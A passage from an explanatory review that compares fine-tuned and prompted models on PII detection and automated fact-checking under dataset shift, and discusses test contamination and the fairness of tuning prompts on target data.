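| Type | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
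| People | 0.967 → **0.951** | 0.967 → **0.951** | 0.733 → 0.777 |
| Locations | 0.725 → 0.457 | 0.725 → 0.457 | 0.938 → **0.471** |
| Phone numbers | Not scored | 0.800 → 0.763 | 1.000 → **1.000** |
| Card numbers | Not scored | 0.900 → **0.700** | 1.000 → 0.543 |
| Social security numbers | Not scored | 1.000 → **1.000** | 1.000 → 0.922 |
| IP addresses | Not scored | 1.000 → **1.000** | 1.000 → 0.863 |

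The overall figures imply that combined recall on people and locations, the two types that all three detectors cover, fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for spaCy and from 0.83 to about 0.63 for Qwen. Qwen, the prompted model, therefore missed more of these entities than the trained spaCy model, despite its higher total.

The detectors also made different kinds of errors. In text without punctuation, spaCy sometimes merged a name with the words after it. Presidio's rules missed email addresses with "at" and "dot" spelled out, and phone numbers with extensions. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers, and the processing program could not read its output for 14 of the messy texts. Qwen also tended to include the city in a longer street address. This counted as a missed location, although a redaction tool would still have hidden the city.

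Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend combining the three methods, since rules can handle fixed formats and a general model can handle unusual phrasing. Their experiment doesn't measure how much fine-tuning helps or hurts transfer, because they trained none of the detectors on the tidy texts. All the texts were synthetic, and the 560 messy ones came from only 56 templates.

### A fact-checking result that looks like transfer

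Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared nine systems on four datasets. The systems decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In the SciFact dataset, experts wrote the claims about biomedical research. ClimateCheck pairs social media claims about the climate with scientific abstracts. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the systems:

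| System | Input | SciFact | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, fine-tuned | Claim only | 43.8 | **60.7** |
| Word-frequency classifier | Claim only | 39.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | Claim only | 39.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | Claim and retrieved evidence | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| SANCTUARY, runner-up in a 2025 competition | Claim and retrieved evidence | **70.0** | 31.5 |

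Usmanova and colleagues trained Longformer, a fine-tuned language model, and the word-frequency classifier separately on each dataset's own training examples. Both models' ClimateCheck scores are therefore in-distribution, so Longformer's large apparent advantage over the prompted model there doesn't show that it transfers better. Both did well without any evidence as input, which suggests that many of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the claims. Training Longformer on SciFact and applying it to ClimateCheck, which has the same three labels, would test transfer.

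Poor evidence also lowered the prompted model's accuracy. With the same prompt, adding retrieved documents lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on ClimateCheck by 19 points, and replacing those documents with the evidence chosen by human annotators raised it by 15. A prompted system may therefore score low because of the search that supplies its input.

Results for general models also go out of date quickly. Usmanova and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a sample of 55 ClimateCheck claims, without giving it evidence. Its macro-F1 was 60.3, about the same as Longformer's on the full test set, although they had not trained it on the dataset. The sample is so small that either model could be several points better.

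### Familiar tests and tuned prompts

A dataset that is new to a classifier may be familiar to a general model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which of their shifted datasets were new to the general models. Zhang and colleagues searched the public pretraining data of T5, one of the models they fine-tuned, and found no sign of their test datasets. Another matcher, Jellyfish, had been trained on six of the 11 datasets, so they marked its scores on those six as unfair. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4's scores have the same problem, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data.

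Claude Opus 4.8 correctly labelled 81% of 63 sampled real-world claims without being shown any evidence. These claims came from fact-checking websites, so the model may have learned the verdicts during training. It may also have relied on general knowledge or on the fact that most claims in the dataset are false.

Li and colleagues used the same base model for both methods, so both had the same pretraining. This makes the comparison fairer, but the pretraining data could still have included the new source, and fine-tuning might change how well a model uses memorised material. Private records created after the general model's training ended are a stronger test because they rule out memorised answers, though the model's training data will still have included a great deal about travel or banking in general.

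Using labelled data from the target to choose a prompt gives the prompted model another advantage. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* points out that a model with such a prompt is no longer working without training examples, even if its weights stay the same. The best prompted result on Li and colleagues' new source was 0.713, compared with 0.687 for the best fine-tuned model. Picking the best results after seeing the target scores favours prompting here, because it had many combinations of model and prompt to pick from, while fine-tuning had only four base models.

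*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) used a stricter procedure to test a general model on 46 datasets from earlier papers. The study took the model's instructions from each earlier paper's prompt or annotation guidelines and copied the label definitions word for word. It fixed the decision thresholds in advance or set them on development data. On 17 of the 46 datasets, the general model scored between the earlier paper's prompted baseline and that paper's own method.

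A single untested prompt can instead be unfair to the general model, because it may understate what the model can do. The developer of the office assistant could write several prompts, choose one using only the bank's records, and freeze both the prompt and the classifier before testing either on travel records.
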